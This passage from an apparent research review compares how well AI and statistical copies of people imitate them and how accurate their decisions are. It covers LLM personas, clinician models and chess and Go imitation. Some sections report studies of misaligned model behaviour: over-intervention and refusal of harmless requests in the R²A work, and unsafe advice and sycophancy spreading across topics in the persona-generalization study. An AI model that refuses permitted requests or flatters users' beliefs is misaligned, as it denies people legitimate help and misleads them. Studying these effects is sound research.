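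This doesn't explain why practising in character improved fidelity. If anything, the formula implies that it should filter out the childlike style too. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover role-playing. The KL penalty may explain the improvement. When the training prompts contain characters, the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour in character. Ordinary training on mathematics doesn't protect that behaviour.

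One of their examples shows how accuracy and fidelity can conflict. A model playing a kindergartener is asked for the distance between two points, which is $3\sqrt{13}$. The untrained model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers from 1 to 10, which was the most convincing imitation but a wrong answer. The model trained with the verifiable reward kept a childlike tone but applied the Pythagorean theorem, and left the answer unsimplified as $\sqrt{117}$. The PerMix model reached $3\sqrt{13}$ and credited a friend who was good at math. Oh and colleagues consider this the best balance, though a strict judge could object that this kindergartener also knew the distance formula.

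*Character-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for retrieving their character's attributes, such as worldviews and secrets, before replying. This improved most scores on a role-playing benchmark.

### Characters further apart than people

A model can exaggerate its characters' traits a great deal and still score well on fidelity measures that check only whether the characters rank in the right order. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented characters with 26 attributes each, including a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. The models then answered as each character, rating 44 statements about the character from 1 to 5.

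Their fidelity score is Spearman's rank correlation between the assigned level and the character's average answer for that trait. To measure exaggeration, they used Cohen's $d$, the gap between the average answers of the high and low characters, divided by the standard deviation within those groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}}-\bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

If high characters average 4.5, low characters average 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, $d$ is 6. The table gives averages over the five traits. The last column shows how many of the five answers the characters effectively use. It ranges from 1, if everyone gives the same answer, to 5, if all answers are equally common. For people it is 3.69.

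| Model | Fidelity | Cohen's d | Answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 3.58 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 4.49 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 separated high and low characters by more than 6 standard deviations. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues note that differences between groups of people are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and that statisticians conventionally call a difference of 2 "huge".

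That comparison is too harsh, because those groups of people weren't chosen for being high or low on the trait. If people are sorted into equal thirds by their own trait scores, and the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a $d$ of about 4.1. The rank correlation between third and score is about 0.94, which matches the best fidelity in the table with less than a third of Qwen3-32B's separation. The exaggeration is still real, but the human benchmark for $d$ should be closer to 4 than to 0.5.

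Much of the $d$ of 13.7 must come from characters with the same trait level being too alike. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so a $d$ that large requires a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3. Qwen3-32B's highly extraverted characters, for instance, probably give nearly identical answers about extraversion, whatever their jobs, ages and countries.

Fine-tuning on characters from literature produced the two CoSER models. For Llama, it lowered $d$ from 7.8 to 4.1, almost exactly the figure for people sorted into thirds, but fidelity also fell, from 0.92 to 0.80. The fine-tuned model used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and 83.7% of its answers were 3. Its characters became less extreme mostly because they no longer expressed much personality. For Qwen3-32B, $d$ fell from 13.7 to 9.6 and fidelity only from 0.94 to 0.92, though the fine-tuned model also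 used fewer of the available answers.

HER-32B, which had reinforcement learning after its character fine-tuning, has a $d$ of 11.0 and uses almost as many answers as people do. But its characters resemble fewer real people. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of 2,058 human respondents whose pattern of answers was close to that of at least one simulated character. It was 64% for Qwen3-32B, 56% for CoSER-Qwen-32B and 38% for HER-32B. MiniMax-M2-Her barely followed the assigned traits, but its share was even lower, at 6%.

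A questionnaire is also a poor guide to how a character will act. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers about themselves with their behaviour, and found weak or no links where research on people would predict them, such as between self-regulation and avoiding risk. A model that rates its character as extremely cautious might still take as many risks as any other model.

### Overdoing a useful trait

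Some descriptions do specify when a trait should appear, which makes exaggeration easier to measure. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, wrote one for an "accountable professional" with four commitments:

- ask for information that is missing, and otherwise proceed;
- admit when a task is impossible, and otherwise complete it;
- challenge a false premise, and otherwise address the question;
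- hold a position under pressure, and give it up for better evidence.

They tested the first three on 672 questions. In some, the professional should intervene by asking, declining or objecting, and in the rest they should just do the task. Adding the description raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 58.07% to 69.22% on questions where it should intervene, but lowered it from 85.70% to 70.63% on those where it should not. The average of the two fell from 71.9% to 69.9%. The model intervened more often on both kinds of question, even though the description told it to proceed when nothing was wrong.

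To find out whether better wording would solve this, Zhang and colleagues wrote 164 variants of the description. Sixty-four combined four strengths of each of the three commitments in every possible way (4 × 4 × 4), and the other 100 came from a wider design with five strengths of each. They tested all 165 prompts, including the original, on the same questions, plotted success at intervening against success at not intervening when there was no need to, and drew the Pareto frontier.

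Their trained model lies beyond that frontier. It scored 75.33% on cases where it should intervene and 82.11% on cases where it should not, for an average of 78.7%. None of the 165 prompts reached that combination. However, the untrained model is still 3.59 points better at not intervening, and both models are on the frontier if the comparison includes it.

The training has two stages. The model first learns by SFT from statements of who the professional is, explanations of when each commitment applies, and complete worked tasks. Reinforcement learning then removes the description from the prompt and rewards the model for choosing the right kind of action and carrying it out well:

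$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right action}]\,(\lambda_S+\lambda_R h)$$

Here $h$ is the quality of the response, the $\lambda$ weights set the importance of each part, and a wrong action earns nothing.

Both stages seem to matter. On a separate test of when to ask for clarification, a model trained only by reinforcement learning answered directly in 99.90% of the cases where it should, but never asked when it needed to. A model trained with both stages answered directly in 77.25% of the cases where it should and asked in 85.10% of the cases where it needed to. Teaching only the identity and the principles also shifted the model toward answering without improving its judgment. Correct choices rose by 4.85 points where the model had enough information to answer and fell by 7.99 points where it still needed to ask.

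These results don't show that learning a character caused the improvement. A larger model wrote the worked tasks, so ordinary demonstrations of good judgment might have produced the same improvement. The prompts also varied according to a fixed plan instead of being optimised, so a better prompt may exist. The trained model still overreacts to some harmless requests that look harmful. It refused 43.67% of a set of them, compared with 21.46% for the untrained model and 69.52% for the model with the original description.

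### Moving along a line or changing it

Training can also spread a character to topics outside the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with a sycophantic character that agrees with whatever the user believes.

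They compared the two rates after a probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale, the results for each pair of topics fall near a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the slope. For example, if $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If further training raised the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate would rise to 54%.

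Changing the learning rate, training duration or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved the models along the line. A gentler setting reduced unsafe repair advice mainly by reducing unsafe medical advice too. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay or adapter size altered the slope by at most 0.13.

The choice of layers had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only three consecutive layers at a time. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for the unsafe character. If the aim is to keep a character within its topic, a lower slope pushes the Pareto frontier outward, whereas changing the learning rate only moves along it.

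A lower slope alone doesn't guarantee less spread, because two lines can cross. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore matched runs that showed the character at nearly equal rates on the trained topic and compared their rates on other topics. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate on other topics in 63.2% of 1,450 comparisons, by a median of only 1.95 points. When both models showed the character at least half the time on the trained topic, training the last layers lowered the rate on other topics in 94.4% of comparisons, by a median of 28.23 points. The choice of layers thus matters mostly once the model has learned the character well.

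The lines also carry over from one model to another less well than a plot of all the models together suggests. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both characters. Some predictions for the unsafe character were worse than using the fifth model's own average.

The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. The models were about as sycophantic on other topics as on the one they were trained on, whether training changed the first layers or the last.

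## Copies that outperform the person: clinicians and game players

A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and a chess move can win or lose the game, so researchers can score copies of clinicians and chess players on their results as well as on their likeness to the person. A copy sometimes gets better results than the person, even when it has learned only from that person's decisions.

### Formulas that diagnose better than their clinicians

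*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with simple formulas that copied them. The psychologists had assessed 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated on an 11-step scale how psychotic the profile looked.

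For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's own ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses in this step. He then correlated both the ratings and the weighted sums with the true diagnoses.

The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas, and 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the cases and tested them on the other half, 86% still did better. When he fitted them to only 86 cases, 72% did better on new patients.

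The gains were small, at most 0.07, and four formulas did very slightly worse than their psychologists. The advantage also varied between groups of patients. In one of the seven groups, the psychologists averaged 0.20 and their formulas 0.13.

### Why a copy can beat its judge

The *lens model* equation shows when a formula will do better than the judge it copies. It treats the judge and the true outcome as two things that the same cues (here, the MMPI scores) can predict:

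$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth from the cues.
- $R_s$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the judge's ratings from the cues.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained.

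The copy is itself a linear formula, so a linear formula predicts it perfectly. Setting $R_s=1$ gives its correlation with the truth:

$$r_m=G\,R_e$$

Suppose $G=0.9$, $R_e=0.7$, $R_s=0.8$ and $C=0$. The judge's correlation with the truth is $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.504$, while the copy's is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The judge would outperform the copy only if $C$ were above 0.29.

The part of a judge's ratings that the formula can't explain comes from inconsistency, which can only lower accuracy, and from any real skill at reading combinations of scores, which a weighted sum can't express. The formula drops both. Goldberg's averages were $G=0.68$, $R_e=0.46$, $R_s=0.77$ and $C=0.08$. With these values, the formula gains about 0.07 in accuracy from perfect consistency and loses about 0.05 from dropping the non-linear skill, which leaves roughly the 0.03 gain he observed.

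Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient also removes much of the inconsistency. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the truth, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to them. The formula had little inconsistency left to remove, so its main effect was to lose some of the psychologists' skill. Averaging also did better than a formula fitted to a typical psychologist's ratings, but it requires every psychologist to assess every patient.

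### Better diagnoses, incomplete likeness

$R_s$ is also the correlation between a formula's ratings and those of the psychologist it copies, and for a typical formula it was 0.77. Part of the remaining difference was noise, but part was the psychologist's non-linear skill, which a more accurate copy would have reproduced.

A copy may not need to capture much about the individual to diagnose well. Goldberg also tested a formula that adds three MMPI scales and subtracts two others, all with equal weight. Its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for the best copy of a psychologist, but the formula had an advantage because its design drew on known diagnoses. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues more broadly for equal weights. If they work about as well as carefully fitted ones, a copy can outperform its psychologist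 mainly by adding the scores that point towards psychosis and subtracting those that point away from it. Good diagnoses are then weak evidence that the copy has learned how a particular psychologist weighs the scores.

Copying also preserves consistent mistakes. If a psychologist consistently treats a high score on an irrelevant scale as a sign of psychosis, the formula will too, with less variation. Goldberg proposed the method for cases where reliable records of the true outcomes don't exist. With good records, fitting a formula to the outcomes works better. On his data, the best such formula reached 0.46, though it was tested on the same patients used to fit it.

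### Choosing how far to leave the human model

Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists even though no one trained the formulas to be accurate. In games, developers can aim for better decisions directly by combining a model of human play with an estimate of how good each move is.

Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the human model gives to move $a$, and $Q(a)$ the move's estimated value. The developer looks for new probabilities $\pi(a)$ that have a high expected value but stay close to the human model:

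$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new probabilities to the human model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that divergence costs. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the solution requires the derivative of this expression with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to equal the same constant $\mu$:

$$Q(a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}-\lambda=\mu$$

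Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the human model gives a probability of 0.8 to a weak move with value 0 and 0.2 to a better move with value 1. With $\lambda=1$, the better move's weight becomes 0.2 × $e$, or about 0.544, and the weak move's weight stays at 0.8. The better move's probability therefore rises from 20% to 0.544/1.344, or about 40%.

| λ | Probability of the better move | KL divergence |
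|---|---|---|
| human model only | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |

Lowering $\lambda$ always moves the copy away from the human model, but not necessarily away from the people it models. If they choose the better move 20% of the time, as the human model predicts, any change makes the copy less like them. If they choose it 40% of the time, the human model has underestimated them, and setting $\lambda=1$ improves both the likeness and the play. In that case, better play reduces the likeness only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

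Loose training pairs take no account of which decision is better, whereas a low $\lambda$ favours moves with a higher estimated value.

### Chess and Go: two scores that rise together, then part

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured this in several games. For chess, they used Maia, a family of neural networks that other researchers had trained to predict the moves of players on the website Lichess, with each network covering a narrow range of ratings. For Go, they trained their own network on professional games.

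They combined each network with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying possible continuations, and used 50 continuations per move. The search tries more continuations of moves that are likely under the human model and of moves that have turned out well so far. The setting $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls the balance between the two, and a higher value keeps the search closer to the human model. With 50 continuations, the search works roughly like a $\lambda$ of $c_{\text{puct}}/7$, though not exactly, because tree search implicitly uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

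The table shows how often the most likely move matched the one people played, and how the search performed against the same human model without search. A draw counts as half a win. The chess results are for players rated 1900 to 1999.

| $c_{\text{puct}}$ | Chess, moves matched | Chess, games won | Go, moves matched | Go, games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
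| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering the setting to 2 makes the chess copy better at both winning and matching people's moves than it is at 5, at 10 or with no search. The trade-off starts only below 2, where the copy's share of games won rises from 88.0% to 94.4% while its matched moves fall from 54.3% to 52.4%. At a setting of 1, it still matches more moves than the human model alone.

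Some of the winning margin comes from how the programs chose their moves. Both picked moves at random, weighted by probability, so the human model sometimes played a move to which it had given a low probability, and such moves were often bad. With much less randomness, the search's share of wins at a setting of 10 fell from 72.2% to 62.4%, but it barely changed at settings of 2 and below.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that search improves prediction because stronger players plan further ahead, and the results across ratings support this. For players rated around 1100, search raised the share of matched moves by at most 0.2 points, and a setting of 2 was already worse than no search. The gain also tended to be larger in slower games. For the 1900 group, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in the slowest games, though the second figure is less certain. Moderate search also gave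 higher probabilities to the moves people played, so it improved more than the model's top prediction.

These results don't show that the copies outplayed the people. The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the players they imitate, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes, much as Goldberg's formulas removed inconsistency. But the 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points below its players, except in very fast games, so search may at first only bring it up to their level. Jacob and colleagues did not test the copies against people, so it is unclear which setting plays at a 1900 level.

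### Diplomacy and Hanabi

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and submit their moves simultaneously. Jacob and colleagues used a version without conversation. Ordinary tree search can't handle simultaneous moves, so they wrote an algorithm, piKL-Hedge, that repeatedly adjusts each player's move probabilities and penalizes divergence from a model of human play. They then played one copy of piKL-Hedge against six copies of the human model. If all seven were equally good, each would score 14.3% on average.

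| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 | 46.5% |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the copy predicted people's moves about as well as the human model did and scored higher. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.001 raised the score much further but made the predictions worse. Removing the human model's influence entirely lowered the score and made the predictions worse still. This may be because a Diplomacy player needs to anticipate the others, and a search that ignores how people play predicts human-like opponents badly. The best setting could differ against other kinds of opponent.

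Hanabi shows the whole range more clearly. In this cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own, and a team can score up to 25 points. Jacob and colleagues trained a human model on about 236,000 two-player games in which people averaged 15.9 points. They then had two copies play together, using the formula derived above. (The values of $\lambda$ are larger because Hanabi's scores are on a larger scale.)

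| λ | Moves matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| human model only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 10 | about the same | 15.2 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 |

On its own, the human model scores about half as much as its players do. At $\lambda=10$ it comes close to their average score without matching fewer of their moves. At $\lambda=2$ it scores almost six points more than they do, and its share of matched moves falls by only 1.2 points. Lowering $\lambda$ from 2 to 0.5 adds only 1.5 points to the score but reduces the share of matched moves by another 6.4 points.

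The human model can also outscore people without any search. It scored 8.8 points when it drew moves at random according to its probabilities, but averaged 19.7 when it always chose the most likely move. Its share of matched moves stays at 63.6% because that figure is already based on the most likely move.

### Copying one chess player from twenty games

All of these game models copy groups rather than individuals. An earlier method for adapting Maia to individual players improved its predictions only with about 5,000 games per player, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have that many. With 1,000 games, it made the predictions worse.

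In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues reduced the number of games needed to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. It builds on Maia-2, a single network for all ratings that represents each rating range with an embedding. They first trained the network further on players with long histories, giving each one a separate embedding. For a new player, another network selects the most similar of these players and averages their embeddings to get a starting point. Training then adjusts only the new player's embedding.

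Maia-2 matched 51.46% of moves by 110 players it had not seen before. Maia4All matched 53.22% after 20 games from each player and 53.65% after 500, so most of the gain came from the first 20 games. Some of the gain may come from the extra training making the network better at predicting players in general. Starting each new player's embedding from their rating range instead of from similar players lowered the 20-game result to 52.49%, so the search for similar players accounts for about 0.7 points of the gain. Testing each embedding on other people's games would show how much of the rest is specific to the player.

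The network that finds similar players picked the right player out of 1,100 in 89% of cases when given about 20 games from someone in its training set. Tang, Jiao and colleagues used it on people's own moves, but running the same test on the copies' moves would show whether the copies are equally recognisable. The paper's main results don't include the copies' playing strength either, so they can't show a trade-off between strength and likeness.

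### Good moves or personal habits

For very strong players, information about which moves are good helps predict what they will play much more than information about who is playing. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) started with Maia-3, a newer model of human play, and added Stockfish's evaluations of its 16 most likely moves. Stockfish is a program that plays far better than any person. A small network learned from people's games how much these evaluations should change each move's probability. The network replaces a fixed $\lambda$ and learns when people find the better move and when they don't.

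Carlson measured the average negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to the move the person played, so lower is better. The new system reduced this figure by 21.9% for players rated above 3000 on Lichess, but by less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800. A smaller experiment supports the idea that the evaluations caused most of the improvement. When Carlson trained two otherwise identical versions, the one with evaluations did 9.6% better for players above 3000, while the one without them barely improved on Maia-3. In Go, a similar system improved predictions for professionals by about 2% and made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

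Adding a personal embedding improved predictions by another 1.1% for players above 3000. With both additions, the share of matched moves rose from 61.1% to 68.4%. For club players, the improvement from the embedding grew as ratings fell, from 0.28% just below 2500 to 1.39% between 1000 and 1250. Carlson attributes this to weaker players choosing from a wider range of moves, which leaves more room for personal habits. Making a copy of an elite player choose better moves may therefore also make it more accurate, but doing the same to a copy of a beginner could remove much of what is personal.

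### When search makes a copy worse at matching

Search doesn't always improve prediction. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) trained embeddings for 16 leading players, including Fischer, Kasparov and Tal, and then added tree search. To measure style distance, they placed each move on a two-dimensional map based on the positions before and after it, divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid, and compared how often the copy's and the player's moves fell in each square.

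| Copy | Moves matched | Style distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| with player embeddings | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| with embeddings and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| (the player's own other games) | | 0.046 |

On these figures, search made the copies much worse at matching individual moves but brought them closer to the players' overall pattern. Sogliuzzo and colleagues see this as evidence that move matching is an incomplete measure of style. They also warn that search and compressing positions into a map may smooth out differences, which would lower the distance without making the style more faithful.

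The fall of 19 points in matched moves is suspiciously large. The search used a $c_{\text{puct}}$ of 1.5 and 100 simulations, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.15. That is nearly the same as the setting of 1 in the earlier chess results, where search slightly improved prediction. The drop may therefore come more from poor estimates of the positions' value or an error in the search than from a general conflict between planning and imitation.

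The lower style distance is also hard to interpret. The average copy's distance from its player is 0.101, the same as the distance between the two most similar players. A copy of Tal would be convincing only if it were closer to Tal than to any of the other 15 players, but the published comparison gives only each copy's distance from its own player.

### Strength and likeness in copies of grandmasters

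A model trained on great players' games can still play much worse than they do. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model for each of ten grandmasters on that player's games, written as lists of moves. Every copy played better than the general chess model it started from. But the copies scored only around 0.6 points per game against Stockfish at its weakest level, which any grandmaster would beat almost every time.

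Frisoni and colleagues then combined the five strongest copies into one model that chooses which of them to rely on in each position. It outplayed each of the separate copies. Goldberg similarly found that the psychologists' averaged ratings were more accurate than a typical individual's. In both cases, though, the combination is no longer a copy of any one person.

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested whether copies of eight grandmasters would reproduce the games the players had played against each other. The training data excluded all these games. One method replaced the model's rating input with an embedding of the player. Another re-ranked the model's five likeliest moves according to the player's habits. After seeing the results, Hanna also combined the two methods without further training.

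In every version, Hanna strengthened the copies' play with a rule of the same form as the formula for $\pi(a)$ above. The rule multiplies the probability of each of the five most likely moves by $e^{-2d}$, where $d$ is how many pawns worse the move is than the best of the five, according to Stockfish. This is the same as using the formula with value measured in pawns and $\lambda=0.5$. A move one pawn worse than the best keeps about 14% of its weight relative to the best.

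The table compares the copies' games with the real ones. Each distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| Copies | Distance in results | Distance in openings |
|---|---|---|
| not personalised | 0.164 | 0.554 |
| player embedding | 0.150 | 0.537 |
| re-ranking | 0.163 | 0.437 |
| both | 0.152 | 0.444 |

The distance in results measures how closely a copy's rates of wins, draws and losses match the person's, not how good those results are. The embedding mainly improved this score, while re-ranking mainly improved the choice of openings. All three personalised versions are on the Pareto frontier, but the version that combines both methods comes within 0.01 of the best result on each score. Most of the apparent conflict between the two scores therefore came from using only one method at a time.

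Even perfect copies would not reach a distance of zero, because each pair of players had only 25 to 131 real games. Hanna estimated that chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.11 in results and 0.31 to 0.38 in openings. This chance distance was smaller for the re-ranked copies, which may explain about half of their improvement in openings.

Another test gives better evidence that the copies learned individual habits. Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight learned styles to the eight players. With re-ranking, the correct assignment gave the closest match to the real openings. For match results, it ranked only 8,096th.

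## How to report a trade-off honestly

Hanna's copies of grandmasters did best on one score with a player embedding and best on the other with re-ranking, so a paper that reported only one score could have made either method look like the better one. Most of the experiments described so far leave room for this kind of choice. The procedure below reduces that room. It is meant for researchers who compare several copies of the same people on decision accuracy and imitation fidelity, though most of it applies to any two scores.

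### A procedure

1. Name the people the model is meant to copy, and state whether "accuracy" means agreeing with them or being right. State the scoring rule too, including any partial credit for near misses.

2. Choose the main metric before looking at test results. Chen and colleagues give six scores for each copy on VariErr. If two methods were equally good and the six scores were independent, the chance of a "significant" gain at the 5% level on at least one of them would be $1-0.95^6$, or 26%. Real scores overlap, so the chance is lower than that, but it is still above 5%.

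3. Run each method at several values of the setting that moves the model, such as the pair policy or $\lambda$. A single value can't show whether a method is better or has just landed at a different point on the same frontier. Rival methods need the same treatment. The main prompts in the annotator study contain fifty past answers, but on VariErr, Llama with a profile did better with three. It matched 47% of labels instead of 41%, and the classifier gave the target person a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.26. (With five answers the figures were 34% and 0.07, so the best number is hard to guess.) Choose the value on development items, because picking the best test result would flatter the prompt.

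4. Publish every point, including the dominated ones. Without them, readers can't tell a trade-off from a few badly chosen settings.

5. Give every version the same amount of data and the same number of updates, or at least print both numbers. Otherwise an effect of looser pairs may really be an effect of longer training.

6. Use one metric to select the saved version and a different one to evaluate it. Chen and colleagues used separate classifiers, but the two have the same design and share most of their training texts, so a copy that exploits a quirk of one may exploit it in the other. People, or a judge of another kind, provide a stronger check.

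7. Report each person separately. Qwen's loosest copies on VariErr lost 21 judgments compared with the strict ones. That could be about five per annotator, or it could be one annotator's copy losing 21 points by itself. Averages can also hide opposite effects. Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, changed how Pinterest, a site where people save images, weighs two goals in its recommendations. One version raised saves by 0.36% overall. Saves rose by 3.36% among regular visitors who seldom saved anything and fell by 1.42% among the least active users.

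8. Include a copy made without personal data, and the person's own score. The copy without personal data shows how little the data may have added, as it did for the digital twins, and the person's own score shows roughly how much room is left.

9. Publish the parts of any combined score. When Chen and colleagues split ImiScore into its parts, CAPO had raised Llama's score on VariErr by 0.008. But the classifier's probability for the intended annotator had gone from 0.699 to 0.697, so the copies had not become easier to attribute.

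10. Treat scores above the person's own level as exaggeration. An ImiScore of 1.05 is as far from the person as 0.95. Chen and colleagues also warn that such scores indicate more recognisable behaviour, not more authentic behaviour. Small excesses may be noise, and a score of 1.01 with an interval that includes 1 is best described as level with the person.

### How much of the difference is luck

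Qwen's label accuracy on VariErr was 62.7% with same-label pairs and 57.5% with no restriction. If each of the 400 judgments were an independent draw with a probability $p$ of matching the annotator, the standard error of the accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}}$$

For $p$ near 0.6, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.025. The standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is about 0.035, so the fall of 0.052 is 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 12 points lower to 1.5 points higher.

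This calculation treats the two accuracies as if each came from its own test items, but both sets of copies answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of items would have lowered both accuracies, and that shared bad luck cancels in the difference. What matters is the number of judgments that only one of the copies got right. If the strict copy alone was right $b$ times and the loose copy alone $c$ times, the difference in standard errors is roughly

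$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $b-c$ is 21. The published totals don't give $b+c$, but the table shows how much depends on it.

| Only the strict copy right | Only the loose copy right | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 61 | 40 | 2.1 |
| 107 | 86 | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that the two copies' successes are unrelated. But both copies started from the same fine-tuned adapters and then received fewer than 90 small updates, so their answers probably overlap a great deal. If one copy was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 115 judgments, the fall passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anyone with both sets of outputs can count these judgments.

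The formula still assumes that the 400 judgments are independent, but each item receives four of them, one from each annotator's copy. An odd sentence pair may cause all four copies to err. If judgments on the same item correlate at 0.2, the standard error of an accuracy grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+3\times0.2}$, or 1.26.

A bootstrap that resamples items deals with both problems. It draws 100 test items at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all four judgments from both sets of copies for each item drawn, then computes the difference in accuracy. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

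Even this interval accounts only for chance in which test items were selected. Training again with a different random seed might give a different accuracy, and four other annotators might react differently to loose pairs. Measuring this variation takes more training runs and more annotators.

### What overlapping intervals mean

Chen and colleagues used this kind of bootstrap to compare the ImiScore results of their main CAPO copies with those of copies that had only fine-tuning. Brackets show 95% intervals.

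| Dataset | Model | Fine-tuning only | CAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Llama | 0.971 [0.947, 0.991] | 0.995 [0.984, 1.010] | 0.024 |
| R2 | Qwen | 0.934 [0.902, 0.964] | 0.973 [0.949, 0.992] | 0.039 |
| VariErr | Llama | 0.951 [0.887, 1.011] | 0.969 [0.910, 1.028] | 0.018 |
| VariErr | Qwen | 0.864 [0.795, 0.936] | 0.893 [0.823, 0.969] | 0.029 |

The intervals overlap in every row, but on R2, CAPO failed to beat fine-tuning in only 1.7% of the paired resamples for Llama and 2.4% for Qwen. Those are one-sided p-values. Doubling them gives two-sided values of 0.034 and 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05. On VariErr the gains are about the same size but the intervals are much wider, so the data are about as consistent with no gain as with a gain twice the observed one.

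With no restriction on pairs, Qwen's ImiScore on VariErr was 0.955, which lies inside the strict policy's interval of 0.823 to 0.969. The strict copies could plausibly have scored 0.955 on another hundred items, so this comparison alone doesn't show that loosening the pairs helped. It also doesn't show that the two policies are equally recognisable, because the interval covers only the error in the strict score. A test of the difference has to include the error in the loose score too, and resample both on the same items.

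A rough estimate is possible without the outputs. The strict interval implies a standard error of about 0.037. If the loose score has the same error and the two are independent, the gain of 0.067 is about 1.3 standard errors. Pairing the scores would raise that past 1.96 only if they correlated at about 0.58 or more across resamples. The R2 results suggest that a correlation that high is unlikely, because their p-values and intervals imply around 0.3 for Llama and close to zero for Qwen. These correlations may be low because each resample also builds new random groups of outputs for the classifier, which adds noise the two scores don't share.

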